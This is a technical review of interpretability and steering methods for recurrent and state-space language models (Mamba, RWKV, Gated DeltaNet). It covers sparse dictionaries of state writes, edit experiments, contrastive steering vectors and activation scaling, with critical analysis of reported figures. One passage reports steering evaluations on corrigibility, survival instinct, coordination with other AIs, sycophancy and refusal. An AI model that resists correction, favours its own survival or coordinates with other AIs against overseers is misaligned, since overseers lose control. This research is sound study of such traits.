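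Nagaraj (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, reports an even closer match, between Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens. According to the abstract, 99.98% of Mamba's features cluster towards the upper end of Jaccard similarity. For two features, this is normally the number of tokens that activate both divided by the number that activate at least one. The result is hard to reconcile with the 0.81 that Wang and colleagues found for two sets of SAEs on a single model, although the measures differ. Any two features that fire on nearly every token have a high Jaccard similarity, so the figure is hard to interpret unless we know how often the features fire.

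### A word that enters the state one token late

Wang and colleagues learned more about memory from patching than from the features. They studied how Mamba-130M completes a repeated pattern. If a text has mentioned "Anna Bell" and "Anna" comes up again, the model should predict "Bell". They ran the model on a second text with a different surname, then copied one layer's state from just before the repeated "Anna" in that run into the original run. Copying the state of layer 17 lowered the score of "Bell" the most. Layer 20 had a weaker effect, and the other layers had almost none.

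Within layer 17, the write that mattered came at the token after "Bell". The short convolution had blended "Anna" and "Bell" into that token's input, and the layer stored the pair from that input. The architecture allows the layer to store "Bell" as soon as it arrives. The study found the same delay in an early look at another task, and the reason for it is unknown.

Anyone who labels writes by their tokens has to allow for the fact that a write can store information about an earlier token. In "Anna Bell laughed", the write at "laughed", rather than the one at "Bell", may store the surname.

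### A dictionary with the shape of a write

An SAE for a full Mamba-2 layer state would need hundreds of billions of weights, but an SAE for one head's state is manageable. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, a hybrid whose recurrent layers are Gated DeltaNet, each head's state is a 128 × 128 matrix, or 16,384 numbers. One could flatten this matrix and train an ordinary SAE on it.

The trouble is what the dictionary entries, or atoms, would then look like. A token's write is an outer product, so every column is a multiple of the same value vector. A flat atom can be any matrix at all, including

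$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which takes at least two writes to build. A flat atom for a 128 × 128 state can mix up to 128 writes. An atom from a residual-stream SAE doesn't fit the state either, because it is a vector and has no key to store it under.

*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) restricts every atom to an outer product $u_i p_i^\top$, where $u_i$ is the value side and $p_i$ the key side. This reduces the decoder, the half of the SAE that rebuilds the state, from 16,384 parameters per atom to 128 + 128 = 256. The standard encoder still has 16,384 weights per atom, so an SAE with 2,048 atoms has 34 million parameters in total, compared with 67 million for the flat version. Another variant computes each activation as $\tilde u_i^\top S_t\, \tilde p_i$, the same operation as an outer-product probe, and needs only about 1.1 million.

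Young trained these SAEs on states from 5,000 web texts of 1,024 tokens each. With $M$ for the mean state, training minimises

$$\Big\lVert (S_t - M) - \sum_{i \in \mathrm{TopK}} a_i\, u_i p_i^\top \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{dead}} .$$

TopK keeps only the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero; $k$ was 32 in most runs. The last term is meant to revive atoms that have stopped activating, but it only partly succeeds. In the head that the paper studies most closely (layer 9, head 4), 316 of 2,048 atoms were active on held-out text.

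Outer-product atoms rebuilt the state almost as well as flat atoms in two of the three layers tested. Their squared error was 8% higher in layer 1 and 4% higher in layer 9, but 75% higher in layer 17, where a single direction dominates the states less.

Some atoms have recognisable triggers, such as delimiters next to list numerals or fragments of a newly introduced proper name. These descriptions hold for only one training run. When Young retrained the SAE from another seed, fewer than 1% of the atoms had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.9. The number of atoms that resemble the model's own writes was much more stable, varying by 4% to 12% between seeds. A single atom may still be useful for an edit, but there is little reason to treat it as a unit of the model's own storage.

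### Replacing one write with one atom

An SAE can rebuild activations accurately from directions that mean nothing to the model. Young therefore tested the atoms by putting them in the model's memory. At a token where the SAE is active, the experiment takes the atom with the largest activation and edits the state in one of three ways:

- replacement removes the token's write, $\beta_t v_t k_t^\top$, and adds $a_i u_i p_i^\top$
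- deletion removes the write and adds nothing
- the random control removes the write and adds a randomly drawn atom, multiplied by the same $a_i$

The model then continues running. The score is the KL divergence between its final next-token distribution and that of the unedited run, and a lower score is better.

In layer 9, the median divergence was 0.40 for replacement, 1.09 for deletion and 2.02 for the random control. Replacement produced a lower divergence than deletion at 92.4% of 4,851 positions, pooled from head 4 in layers 1, 9 and 17. Averaging this rate over 87 atoms in layer 9, so that frequently active ones don't dominate, gives 89.8%. The choice of head doesn't explain the result, since the rate was between 82.6% and 93.2% in all 15 heads of layer 9 that had any active atoms.

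The random control shows that the atom's direction matters, but not that the atom performs the same function as the missing write. Several of the paper's other results suggest that it often doesn't.

An atom's resemblance to the write it replaces hardly predicts whether the replacement works better than deleting the write. In the layer 9 head, 26 atoms had a negative median cosine with the writes they replaced, yet they still beat deletion in 91.5% of cases. Adding a matrix with a negative cosine moves the state further from its unedited value than deletion alone does, so the improvement in the output must have another source, perhaps the few components of the state that later queries read.

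A cruder method did as well as the outer-product atom. Young trained a flat SAE on the same states, took the single outer product that best approximates its reconstruction of the whole state, scaled it to the size of the missing write and inserted it. This beat deletion at 91.36% of the layer 9 positions, compared with 91.25% for the atom. The baseline follows the main direction of the accumulated state and contains nothing specific to the current token's write. Young attributes the tie to a single direction that dominates the state and that both methods find. If so, the test doesn't distinguish an atom that captures a write from one that captures the state's dominant content. Inserting a neighbouring token's write would be a more demanding control than inserting a random atom.

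Deletion is also an odd baseline in Gated DeltaNet. The delta rule erases old content under the key $k_t$ before adding the new value, and the experiment undoes only the addition. With $\beta_t = 1$, a later query for that key would retrieve neither the old value nor the new one, which may hurt the model more than leaving the state unchanged at that token.

The sizes of the effects are harder to believe than their order. The paper's appendix reports that deleting a single write changed the model's most likely next word in well over half the cases. Yet deleting the writes wherever one of the 222 write-like atoms fired, across 20 whole passages, raised the loss by 0.005 bits per token. The paper also gives median divergences of 0.0004 to 0.0007 for individual atoms in the same head, several hundred times lower than the pooled 0.40. It doesn't explain the discrepancy.

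### Trained on states, tested on writes

The test replaces single writes, but the SAE is trained on accumulated states, so the activation $a_i$ measures how much of an atom the whole state contains, including what earlier tokens wrote.

Suppose ten tokens in a row write the same matrix, of length 1, and nothing decays. The state then has length 10, and a perfect SAE gives the matching atom an activation of 10. Replacing the last write with the atom at this activation adds a matrix of length 10 instead of 1, which is an error of 9. Deleting the write gives an error of 1. In general, an atom with the right direction gives a larger error than deletion whenever its activation is more than twice the length of the write.

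Decay limits the build-up, so the mismatch should be worst in a model without decay, such as the older DeltaNet. Replacement failed there even though the paper's six write-like atoms in that head had a median cosine of 0.997 with the writes. Young also attributes the failure to the accumulated history. The table compares this result with those from other models, with one head per row.

| Model | Median cosine of write-like atoms with the model's writes | Positions tested | Atom beats deletion |
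|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (Gated DeltaNet) | 0.262 | 1,851 | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (Gated DeltaNet) | 0.152 | 600 | 48% |
| DeltaNet 1.3B | 0.997 | 395 | 48.3% |
| Mamba-2 370M | 0.058 | 2,500 | 88.1% |
| RWKV-7 1.5B | 0.180 | 6,591 | 45.3% |

Replacement worked in two of the five models, and the cosines do not predict which two. Mamba-2 has the lowest cosine but the second-highest success rate.

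The failure in Qwen3.5-4B matters most for using the method on larger models. Young rules out poor training because the SAE's squared error was lower than in the 0.8B model, 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ against 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. But squared error depends on the scale of the states, so comparing it across models proves little unless one divides it by the variance of the states. Young proposes training the SAE to match write directions as well as to reconstruct the state, which would address the mismatch directly. Young also claims in an appendix that success rates exceed 89% for Qwen3.5 models from 0.8B to 27B, but the 4B result contradicts this, and the table cited there contains cosines, not success rates.

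Young tested one head of a 1.5B RWKV-7 model. The SAE trained successfully and yielded 200 write-like atoms, but replacing a write with an atom did slightly worse than deleting it. The flat baseline did slightly better than the atoms, but it beat deletion only 47.8% of the time. Atoms beat deletion only in Mamba-2, although the paper's discussion says they did so in both Mamba-2 and RWKV-7. Young reports no test of the logit formula or of generation edits on RWKV-7.

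### Is a Mamba-2 write diagonal?

Young sorts the architectures by the rank of their writes, which is the number of outer products needed to build a write. Young counts one outer product for Gated DeltaNet and DeltaNet and two for RWKV-7, and calls the update in Mamba-2 and another model, GLA, "diagonal". Young uses these categories to explain why cosines are highest in Gated DeltaNet and lowest in Mamba-2.

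Mamba-2's equations don't support this. Each token adds $\Delta_t v_t k_t^\top$ to the state, which is the same kind of outer product as Gated DeltaNet's write. GLA also writes an outer product. The diagonal part of Mamba-2 is the transition, which multiplies the old state by a single number per head. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) uses "diagonal" in this sense when it describes Mamba-2 as a scalar diagonal scan over a matrix state. *WriteSAE* itself gives the state of a Mamba-2 head as a 128 × 64 matrix, which isn't square and so doesn't naturally fit a diagonal write, and it builds its random control for Mamba-2 from outer products.

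The label fits RWKV-7 better than Gated DeltaNet. RWKV-7 removes old content under one key and adds new content under another, so a token can change the state by two outer products. Gated DeltaNet uses the same key for both, so the two changes combine into a single outer product.

The rank of the writes therefore can't explain why the atoms fit Mamba-2's writes less closely than Gated DeltaNet's. The mislabelling also makes it unclear what the Mamba-2 experiment inserted, because the paper describes the atoms there as diagonal. The 88.1% result shows that something learned from the states was better than nothing, but it is weaker evidence for outer-product atoms than it appears. In an earlier run on the same head, the paper's atoms did outperform the flat baseline, by 82.9% to 76.3%.

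### From an edit to a word's score

Suppose an experimenter adds $\varepsilon\, u p^\top$ to a head's state just after token $s$. The effect of this change on the score of a word $y$ at a later token $t$ follows in three steps.

1. **Retention.** Later decay shrinks the change to $\varepsilon\,(\alpha_{s+1}\cdots\alpha_t)\, u p^\top$. This is exact in Mamba-2 and approximate in Gated DeltaNet, where it requires $p$ to be nearly perpendicular to the later keys.
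2. **Match with the query.** Reading the changed state with $q_t$ adds $\varepsilon\,(\alpha_{s+1}\cdots\alpha_t)(p\cdot q_t)\, u$ to the head's output. The query sets the size and sign of this change, but its direction is always that of $u$.
3. **Match with the word.** The output projection $W_O$ carries $u$ into the residual stream. If the higher layers and the final normalisation leave it alone, the word's score changes by its dot product with the word's row of the unembedding matrix, $w_y$.

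Together,

$$\Delta \ell_y \approx \varepsilon\;(\alpha_{s+1}\cdots\alpha_t)\;(p\cdot q_t)\;(W_O u\cdot w_y).$$

Young prints the formula without $W_O$, but the product needs this projection because $u$ has 128 entries and $w_y$ has as many entries as a residual vector. The paper's generation experiments include $W_O$.

With $\varepsilon = 2$, a retention of 0.95 per token over ten tokens, $p = (1, 0)$ and $q_t = (0.5, 0.3)$, the retained fraction is $0.95^{10} = 0.60$ and the match with the query is 0.5. If $W_O u = (1, 2)$ and the word's row is $(1, 1)$, the match with the word is 3, and the score rises by $2 \times 0.60 \times 0.5 \times 3 = 1.8$. This multiplies the word's odds relative to any unaffected word by about 6. A word with the row $(2, -1)$ has a match of 0, so its score doesn't change.

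In Gated DeltaNet, a single overlapping key can change this a lot. If one of the ten tokens has $\beta = 1$ and the key $(0.5, 0.87)$, it subtracts half of that key from $p$, which leaves $(0.75, -0.43)$. The match with the query then falls from 0.5 to about 0.25, and the score rises by 0.9 instead of 1.8.

The paper's main result for this formula is an $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect prediction. The main text describes the formula as having no fitted parameters, but in the appendix one factor is fitted by least squares, separately for each combination of prompt, atom and word. This factor absorbs the retention and whatever the higher layers do to $u$. Because the scale is fitted separately for each combination, a high $R^2$ is weak evidence that the formula can predict the effect of a new edit. Even with fitting, accuracy was high only for the model's top-ranked words and fell to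 about 0.05 at rank 50.

A test without fitting gives a better idea of how well the formula predicts. Young made 2,000 edits to single positions in the 0.8B model and compared the predicted change in a target word's score with the measured change. The sign was right 84.6% of the time. The sizes correlated at only 0.16, and the $R^2$ was −0.06, slightly worse than always guessing the average change. The formula is therefore useful for choosing whether an edit should raise or lower a word's score, but not for working out how strong the edit should be.

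The $R^2$ was also slightly negative on one head of Mamba-2 and one of Qwen3.5-4B. The paper attributes the Mamba-2 result to a different kind of gate, but Gated DeltaNet took its decay from Mamba-2. The first two factors are also exact in Mamba-2, because it has no delta rule to affect $p$. The error more likely arises after the read, where Mamba-2 applies its output gates and the higher layers process the result, or comes from treating the write as diagonal.

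### Erasing an atom and promoting a word

Removing a write at positions where an atom is active should lower the probability of the word that the atom promotes. For one atom in the 0.8B model, Young identified this word as the one with the largest total drop in log-probability under deletion. Across 150 positions, deletion lowered the word's probability by a median of 11%. The word was already very unlikely to be chosen, with a median rank of 68,485 before deletion and 77,444 after, in a vocabulary of about 152,000. Adding the atom at 150 positions where it was not active had no significant effect, even at four times its usual strength.

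The generation edits had much more visible results, and they don't use the dictionary at all. To promote a word $y$, Young computes the value direction that the formula favours straight from the model's weights:

$$u_y = \frac{W_O^\top w_y}{\lVert W_O^\top w_y\rVert} .$$

The edit writes this direction to the state at three consecutive tokens, at three times the size of the model's own write. The model then generates 20 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token, and the edit counts as a success if the target word appears among them.

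The edit raised the success rate from 33.3% to 100% in the 300 trials with target words that the unedited model ranked between 100 and 1,000. For the other three kinds of target, mostly words ranked 17,000th or lower, the rate was 0% with and without the edit. The edit improved their ranks by thousands of places, but they didn't reach the top. Over all 1,200 trials, the rate rose from 8.3% to 25.0%.

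The 300 trials are less independent than they look. The design combined 30 prompts with five positions in the state and eight target words. An even split among the four kinds of target gives the successful group two words. The success rates in that group were 33.3% without an edit, 66.7% with an edit 1.5 times the size of the model's write, and 100% at three times. The pooled figure implies 66.7% at six times. These rates are all multiples of a third, which suggests that the trials fall into a few blocks with identical outcomes. The edited model was also compared only with the unedited model. An equally large write in a random direction would show how often a target appears just because the edit disrupts the usual continuation.

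The same edit failed in Mamba-2. Across 3,600 trials, target words appeared no more often than before, and the median change in their log-probability at the first step was about zero. The formula fails on the same head, so it may have given the wrong direction.

Young used learned atoms to change the style of text generated by Qwen3.5-4B. Using a dictionary trained on the 0.8B model, Young selected the ten atoms most active at sentence boundaries for each head in layer 9 and amplified them during generation. Line breaks per 400 tokens fell from 16.8 to 11.2 when the added activation was five times the atoms' mean at sentence boundaries. At ten times the mean, the count was 13.4, compared with 19.0 for random atoms at the same strength.

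This is better evidence for steering with atoms than the promotion of single words is, because it has a random control, although only at the higher strength. Young chose the strength of five after seeing the results for all four strengths tested, but the effect survives a correction for that choice. It is unclear why the smaller model's dictionary works in the larger one, since nothing in training aligns the coordinates of the 0.8B and 4B models. Amplifying atoms that are active at sentence boundaries also removed line breaks, although one might have expected it to add them, so knowing when an atom fires isn't enough to predict what it does.

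A similar attempt in layer 12 of the 4B model used atoms that were more active on proper nouns. The share of capitalised words stayed about the same, at 8.5% against 8.6%. No atom in that dictionary clearly distinguished proper nouns from other words.

Young presents promoting target words as the first known steering of the memory in a state-space or hybrid recurrent layer. But Paulo and colleagues had already steered recurrent states in 2024 by adding averaged differences between examples. The newer part of Young's method is computing the direction from the output embedding of a chosen word and adding it in a few writes to the state.

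## Adding a steering vector to the residual stream or to the state

Contrastive steering takes its direction from the difference between two sets of examples and needs neither a dictionary nor a target word. Rimsky and colleagues developed the method for Llama 2 in 2023 and called it contrastive activation addition. Paulo and colleagues applied it to Mamba and RWKV a year later, first in the residual stream and then in the recurrent state.

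### From paired examples to a vector

The examples are multiple-choice questions with two answers. One asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. The experimenter runs each question twice, once followed by the letter that matches the behaviour (here corrigibility, so A) and once followed by the other letter. The steering vectors for layer $\ell$ are differences between averages at that letter:

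$$d^{(\ell)} = \mathbb{E}\big[h^{(\ell)} \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[h^{(\ell)} \mid \text{no match}\big], \qquad D^{(\ell)} = \mathbb{E}\big[S^{(\ell)} \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[S^{(\ell)} \mid \text{no match}\big].$$

To steer, the experimenter replaces $h$ with $h + m\,d$ or $S$ with $S + m\,D$. Paulo and colleagues mostly used multipliers $m$ between −3 and 3. A negative multiplier should discourage the behaviour. If the two averages are $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$, their difference is $d = (1, -2)$, and a multiplier of 0.5 changes the vector $(4, 4)$ to $(4.5, 3)$.

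The state vector from such pairs contains less than one might expect. Both versions of a question are identical up to the letter, so every layer's state is identical up to there as well. For one pair, in Mamba-2's notation, with $+$ for the matching letter and $-$ for the other,

$$S^{+}_t - S^{-}_t = (\alpha^{+}_t - \alpha^{-}_t)\,S_{t-1} + \Delta^{+}_t v^{+}_t k^{+\top}_t - \Delta^{-}_t v^{-}_t k^{-\top}_t .$$

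The state summarises the whole question, but the difference records only what layer $\ell$ wrote at the answer letter and how much old content it cleared there. If A and B match the behaviour equally often, the identity of the letter averages out, leaving what the lower layers had computed about the meaning of that answer before layer $\ell$ wrote to the state.

In the conference version, Paulo and colleagues note that each Mamba block has two state tensors, the convolution memory and the recurrent state, but they don't specify whether they edited both. An addition to the convolution memory would disappear within a few tokens, so whether they edited it matters little for long texts but could greatly affect a one-letter answer.

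### What happens after the edited token

Suppose the experimenter adds $m\,d$ to the residual stream at a single token. Once the model moves on to the next token, only the changed writes in the higher layers' memories remain. In a higher layer of Mamba-2, with primes for the values that the layer computes from the edited vector, the state changes by

$$(\alpha'_t - \alpha_t)\,S_{t-1} + \Delta'_t v'_t k'^{\top}_t - \Delta_t v_t k_t^\top .$$

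The first term means that a residual edit changes how much the higher layers forget as well as what they store. If a steering vector lowered a head's retention from 0.99 to 0.95 at every token, the half-life of that head's memory would fall from 69 tokens to 14. The model might then lose track of the conversation for reasons unrelated to the behaviour being steered. Recording the gates with and without steering would reveal this.

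Adding a vector to the state of layer $\ell$, by contrast, does not change that layer's own gates. If the model answers a question in one token, the addition must come before the last read of the state to have any effect.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso partially reverse-engineered how a Mamba model identifies the indirect object of a sentence. They found evidence that layer 39 stores the names linearly and that its convolution shifts them one position forward. Linear storage makes adding the difference between two names a sensible edit, but the edit would belong on the token after the name rather than on the name itself.

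### One addition and repeated additions are different doses

Experimenters usually add a residual steering vector at every token. Doing the same to a state makes the additions pile up. With a constant retention $\alpha$, the total after $n$ additions is

$$m D\,(1 + \alpha + \alpha^2 + \cdots + \alpha^{n-1}) = m D\,\frac{1-\alpha^n}{1-\alpha},$$

which approaches $mD/(1-\alpha)$. The table gives the size of the edit as a multiple of one addition.

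| Retention per token | One addition, 10 tokens later | One addition, 100 tokens later | After 10 additions in a row | After 100 additions in a row | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 9.6 | 63.4 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 10.0 | 95.2 | 1,000 |

A multiplier is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter also reports how often the vector was added. To promote chosen words, Young wrote a direction at three consecutive tokens, which falls between the two schedules.

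A steering vector made from a pair of instructions has a natural unit of strength. Let $S_F$ be a layer's state after "Use French." and $S_E$ its state after "Write in English." Adding $S_F - S_E$ to $S_E$ once at $m = 1$ gives exactly $S_F$, so it has the same effect on the state as replacing the English instruction with the French one. A hundred additions at a retention of 0.99 add up to about 63 times this difference, which could easily push the state outside the range that occurred in training.

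Adding the vector at every token also changes the edit's direction, because heads in one layer have different retention factors. If the vector has equal parts in a head at 0.9 and a head at 0.999, those parts approach 10 and 1,000 times their original size, so almost all of the edit ends up in the second head. A single multiplier can't correct this. To hold the edit constant, the experimenter can add $mD$ once and then add $(1-\alpha_t)\,mD$ at each later token, using each head's own retention. In Gated DeltaNet and RWKV-7, the later additions must also replace what the delta rule removes under the current key.

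The residual stream doesn't accumulate additions in the same way, because the model builds a new vector for each token. But the higher layers' states do accumulate the effects of steering. If every steered token changes a higher layer's write by the same matrix $W$ and leaves its retention $\alpha$ unchanged, the difference between that layer's steered and unsteered states approaches $W/(1-\alpha)$. Steering at every token therefore changes memory more on a long prompt than on a short one, even when the experimenter edits only the residual stream.

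### The 2024 comparison with transformers

Paulo and colleagues expected a compressed state to make recurrent models easier to steer than transformers. They compared Mamba 2.8B with the transformer BTLM-3B, and RWKV-5 7B with Llama-2-7B-chat. Mamba and BTLM are the better-matched pair because both were trained on SlimPajama and then fine-tuned in the same way on a chat dataset, OpenHermes 2.5. RWKV was also fine-tuned this way, but Llama had its developer's own chat training, so differences between the 7B models could come from either the training or the architecture.

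The tests covered seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility, hallucination, myopic reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. Steering the residual stream worked best in the middle layers of all the models. At the 3B scale, the largest shift in the probability of a behaviour was about 0.15 for Mamba, on survival instinct, and about 0.2 for BTLM, on hallucination. Sycophancy and refusal barely moved. At the 7B scale, those two behaviours moved less in RWKV than in Llama. RWKV's shifts were also steadier, whereas in Llama a stronger multiplier didn't always produce a stronger effect.

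The results don't support the hypothesis that recurrent models are easier to steer. If anything, the transformers moved more, though the way Paulo and colleagues chose the layers makes all the shifts look larger than they would in use. For each positive multiplier they report the layer with the highest probability of the behaviour, and for each negative multiplier the layer with the lowest. A vector with no effect would still seem to push the model both ways. If each of Mamba's 64 layers gave an independent noisy reading with a standard deviation of 0.02 around a true effect of zero, the largest reading would average about 0.05, a third of the biggest shift reported for Mamba. Choosing the layer on one set of questions and measuring the effect on another would remove the bias.

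This problem is less serious for RWKV than for Mamba, because positive and negative multipliers had consistent effects across RWKV's layers, which noise wouldn't produce.

Steering strengths aren't comparable across models either. Rimsky and colleagues normalised their steering vectors. Paulo and colleagues chose not to, because activations differ in size between models, so vectors of equal length have unequal effects. That is a fair objection, but using the same multiplier, such as 2, doesn't make the strengths comparable. One could instead compare how much behaviour shifts when steering degrades each model equally, for example when it raises perplexity on ordinary text by 5%. The same measure would allow a comparison between the residual stream and the state within one model.

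### Steering both sites at once

Steering the state changed behaviour in both Mamba and RWKV. Adding vectors to both the residual stream and the state usually changed it slightly more than adding just one, but for every behaviour the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. On survival instinct, where Mamba's responses were very irregular, using both vectors slightly lowered the response.

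Paulo and colleagues suggest that residual steering already alters the state, so steering the state as well adds little. This is plausible because each layer's output feeds into the next, but it depends on where the vectors are added. A vector added to the output of layer $\ell$ changes the states of later layers but not of layer $\ell$ itself, so its effect could overlap with that of an edit to layer $\ell$'s state only in those later layers.

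Two less interesting explanations could also account for this pattern. One is that probabilities saturate. If each edit alone raises a probability from 0.80 to 0.90 and their effects on the log-odds add, both together raise it to 0.95, a gain of 0.15 instead of 0.20. Starting from 0.50, though, two edits that each add 0.15 would together add 0.275 instead of 0.30, so saturation explains only a small shortfall there.

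The other is the choice of layers. Suppose the effects add perfectly within each layer:

| Layer | State alone | Residual alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 34 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The best separate results are 0.10 and 0.12, which sum to 0.22, but the best combined result is 0.17. Even if the two effects simply add at each layer, the largest combined effect cannot exceed the sum of the largest separate effects. So if Paulo and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each condition here too, they would have found less than the sum without any interaction between the sites. Fixing the layer and comparing log-odds would rule out both explanations. To test the proposed explanation, that the overlap runs through the higher layers' states, an experimenter could steer the residual stream while restoring those states to their unsteered values. If the explanation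 is right, the residual vector should lose part of its effect.

It is also unclear how often the state vector was added in these tests. With a retention of 0.99 and a 60-token question, adding it at every token would produce a total about 45 times the size of a single addition. Without that detail, we can't tell whether the state was easy or hard to steer.

### A French story from one addition

For free-form text, Paulo and colleagues do report when they added the vector. They asked RWKV-5 7B for a story about dogs and added a vector to the state once, at the last token before the response. They derived the vector from a single pair of instructions, one to use French and one to write in English, and multiplied it by 0.5. The unsteered model wrote in English about wolves and a quiet suburb, while the steered model wrote in French about a dog called Harry who liked chips.

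The story was in French from its first word, so the edit must have affected the state read that produced the first prediction. It may not still have been affecting the output fifty words later. RWKV-5's decay is constant for each channel, so one can calculate exactly how much of the edit survives in each layer, whatever the text. But once the model has written a French sentence, that sentence is itself a strong reason to continue in French. A control would give the unedited model the same prompt followed by the first few words of the French story. If it continues in French just as reliably, the edit was needed only for the opening. One could also test persistence by forcing the edited model to begin in English and checking whether it switches to French.

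The other published samples suggest that a larger multiplier may strengthen the effect. A steering vector made from the instruction to use the style of a text message minus the instruction to use the style of a novel gave an excited message about new AirPods at a multiplier of 1, with dogs mentioned only in a hashtag. At a multiplier of 2, the entire reply was "U ok?", which fit the style but no longer addressed the request. Formal minus casual language gave ornate prose about an invented kingdom at 2 and a chatty tale about two strays at −2, so reversing the sign worked as intended in that case.

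These eight steered samples show that one edit to the state can redirect a long continuation, but they come without a success rate. There is also no comparison with a single addition to the residual stream at the same token, so the samples don't show that the state is a better place for such an edit.

The prompt also left the choice of language open. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) ran a harder test in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*. They added difference-in-means vectors to the hidden states of three code models to steer the choice of programming language or library, and the vectors often still had an effect when the prompt asked for the opposite. The equivalent test for RWKV would be to add the French vector when the prompt asks for a story in English.

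A one-off edit that lasts through a story in RWKV-5 could also vanish much sooner in RWKV-7, because of the delta rule.

### Multiplying activations at a supposed bottleneck

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) multiplies existing activations by a constant instead of adding a fixed vector. The goal is to improve performance in general, so the method uses no examples of a target behaviour. Multiplying a coordinate by 5 is the same as adding four times its current value, so the equivalent steering vector changes with the input.

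They first looked for a bottleneck in Mamba-130M with stochastic parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into components so that each input uses only a few of them. An entropy score based on these components peaked at layer 20 of the 24, counting from 0. They kept the 668 of 768 coordinates whose activations varied most there, and zeroed each one in turn. Zeroing lowered next-token accuracy by more than 2% for 435 coordinates, and changed it by less than 2% in either direction for another 155. The intervention multiplies the 435 by 5 and the 155 by 2.

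Sunku Mohan and colleagues call the coordinates "activation subspaces" and say that a small number of them carry most of the information, but the intervention rescales 590 coordinates, or 77% of the vector.

The paper gives three conflicting descriptions of which tensor is scaled. In the main text, the activations come from `mixer.ssm`. In the algorithm, the edit is applied to $h_t$, which the paper defines as the hidden state of the recurrence. A diagram marks `dt_proj`, the projection that computes the step sizes, as the steered component. The widths help narrow down which tensor it is.

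| Candidate in Mamba-130M | Numbers per token | What multiplying by 5 would do |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state | 1,536 × 16 = 24,576 | compound from token to token |
| Output of `dt_proj` | 1,536 | change how much the layer forgets and writes |
| Output of the whole mixer | 768 | amplify what the layer adds to the residual stream |
| Residual vector | 768 | shrink the later layers' relative contributions |

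Only the last two have 768 coordinates. The recurrent state is also an unlikely candidate because, with a retention of $\alpha = 0.99$, multiplying the carried state by 5 at every token would make old content almost nine million times larger after ten tokens. Repeatedly multiplying by more than $1/\alpha$ makes old content grow without limit, whereas the effect of repeated additions levels off.

The edit most likely scales the mixer's output just before the layer adds it to the residual stream. If so, it doesn't change the state of layer 20 and affects memory only through what layers 21 to 23 write afterwards. The study is therefore weak evidence about steering a recurrent state, even though it refers to hidden states and recurrent dynamics.

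The main result of *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* is an average improvement of 8.27% on six benchmarks. The current abstract gives this figure for seven models and the conference abstract for five, while the results section attributes it to five architectures other than Mamba. In their conference slides, Sunku Mohan and colleagues describe it as a gain in next-token prediction accuracy, which isn't the same as the share of questions a model answers correctly.

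The figure of about 23% has a similar problem. The slides give it as the average gain, excluding cases at the ceiling or floor. The paper gives 23.32% as Mamba's average gain over the six benchmarks and 17.5% as its largest gain on any of them. An average can't exceed the largest value, so the two figures must use different units, perhaps relative percentages and percentage points.

The paper also compares Mamba-130M with and without steering on three long-context benchmarks:

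| Test | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| RULER, finding a planted fact | 84.0% | 92.0% |
| RULER, aggregation | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| RULER, question answering | 66.7% | 76.0% |
| Long Range Arena, ListOps | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Long Range Arena, retrieval | 61.0% | 61.0% |
| Long Range Arena, image | 25.0% | 35.5% |
| Long Range Arena, Pathfinder | 60.0% | 74.0% |
| LongBench v2, accuracy | 100% | 100% |

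A perfect score on LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long documents, isn't credible for a model with 130 million parameters. Pathfinder is a yes-or-no task, so guessing should score about 50%, but in the same comparison, Mamba-2 scores 1% and GPT-2 scores 100%. These scores suggest an unusual scoring method, so the reported gains are weak evidence until someone reproduces them with the standard method.

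On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, steering the chosen coordinates of layer 20 gave 72.5%, the same score as without steering, although the paper elsewhere claims its biggest gain on this benchmark. Steering random coordinates in the same layer gave 67.0%, and steering other layers gave 59% to 69%. The selection procedure may therefore have found the coordinates that are least harmful to amplify, rather than the ones that limit the model's performance.

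The search for the best factor also improved accuracy by only 1.5 points, from 47.0% without steering to 48.5% at a factor of 5. Accuracy was 43.0% at a factor of 1.5, 47.4% at 2 and 46.0% at 3. The four-point drop at 1.5 followed by a recovery at 2 looks more like noise than a real response to the factor.

Removing activations helped far more than amplifying them. Ablating layer 20 raised accuracy from 63.5% to 77.0%. Zeroing the selected coordinates together raised it to 78.0%, although most of them had lowered it when zeroed individually. Zeroing randomly chosen coordinates in the same layer lowered accuracy to 50.0%. Sunku Mohan and colleagues explain that the layer concentrates information too heavily and over-amplifies some coordinates, so either removing or amplifying activations can help. But multiplying the same coordinates by 5 should make over-amplification worse.

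The retrained architecture, Stable-Mamba, scores higher on many of the tests, but it adds three parallel recurrences, sparse attention, new gates and several other changes at once, so any of these could account for the gains.

The slides attribute the bottleneck to the bias of `dt_proj`, which helps set the step sizes, and report similar bottlenecks at 83% to 90% of the depth in Mamba models up to 2.8B parameters. A direct test of this explanation would change the bias and leave the layer's output alone. Yarden and colleagues came closer to such a test in their phonebook experiments, where they scaled the step sizes directly.

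## Learning the initial state: RWKV state tuning and related methods

A recurrent model normally begins every text with all its states at zero. State tuning replaces these zeros with numbers learned from examples. The experimenter freezes the weights and uses gradient descent to find starting states $S_0^{(1)},\dots,S_0^{(L)}$, one for each layer, that make the desired answer $y$ to each prompt $x$ more likely:

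$$\min_{S_0}\; -\sum_{(x,\,y)}\sum_j \log p\big(y_j \mid x,\, y_{<j};\; S_0^{(1)},\dots,S_0^{(L)}\big).$$

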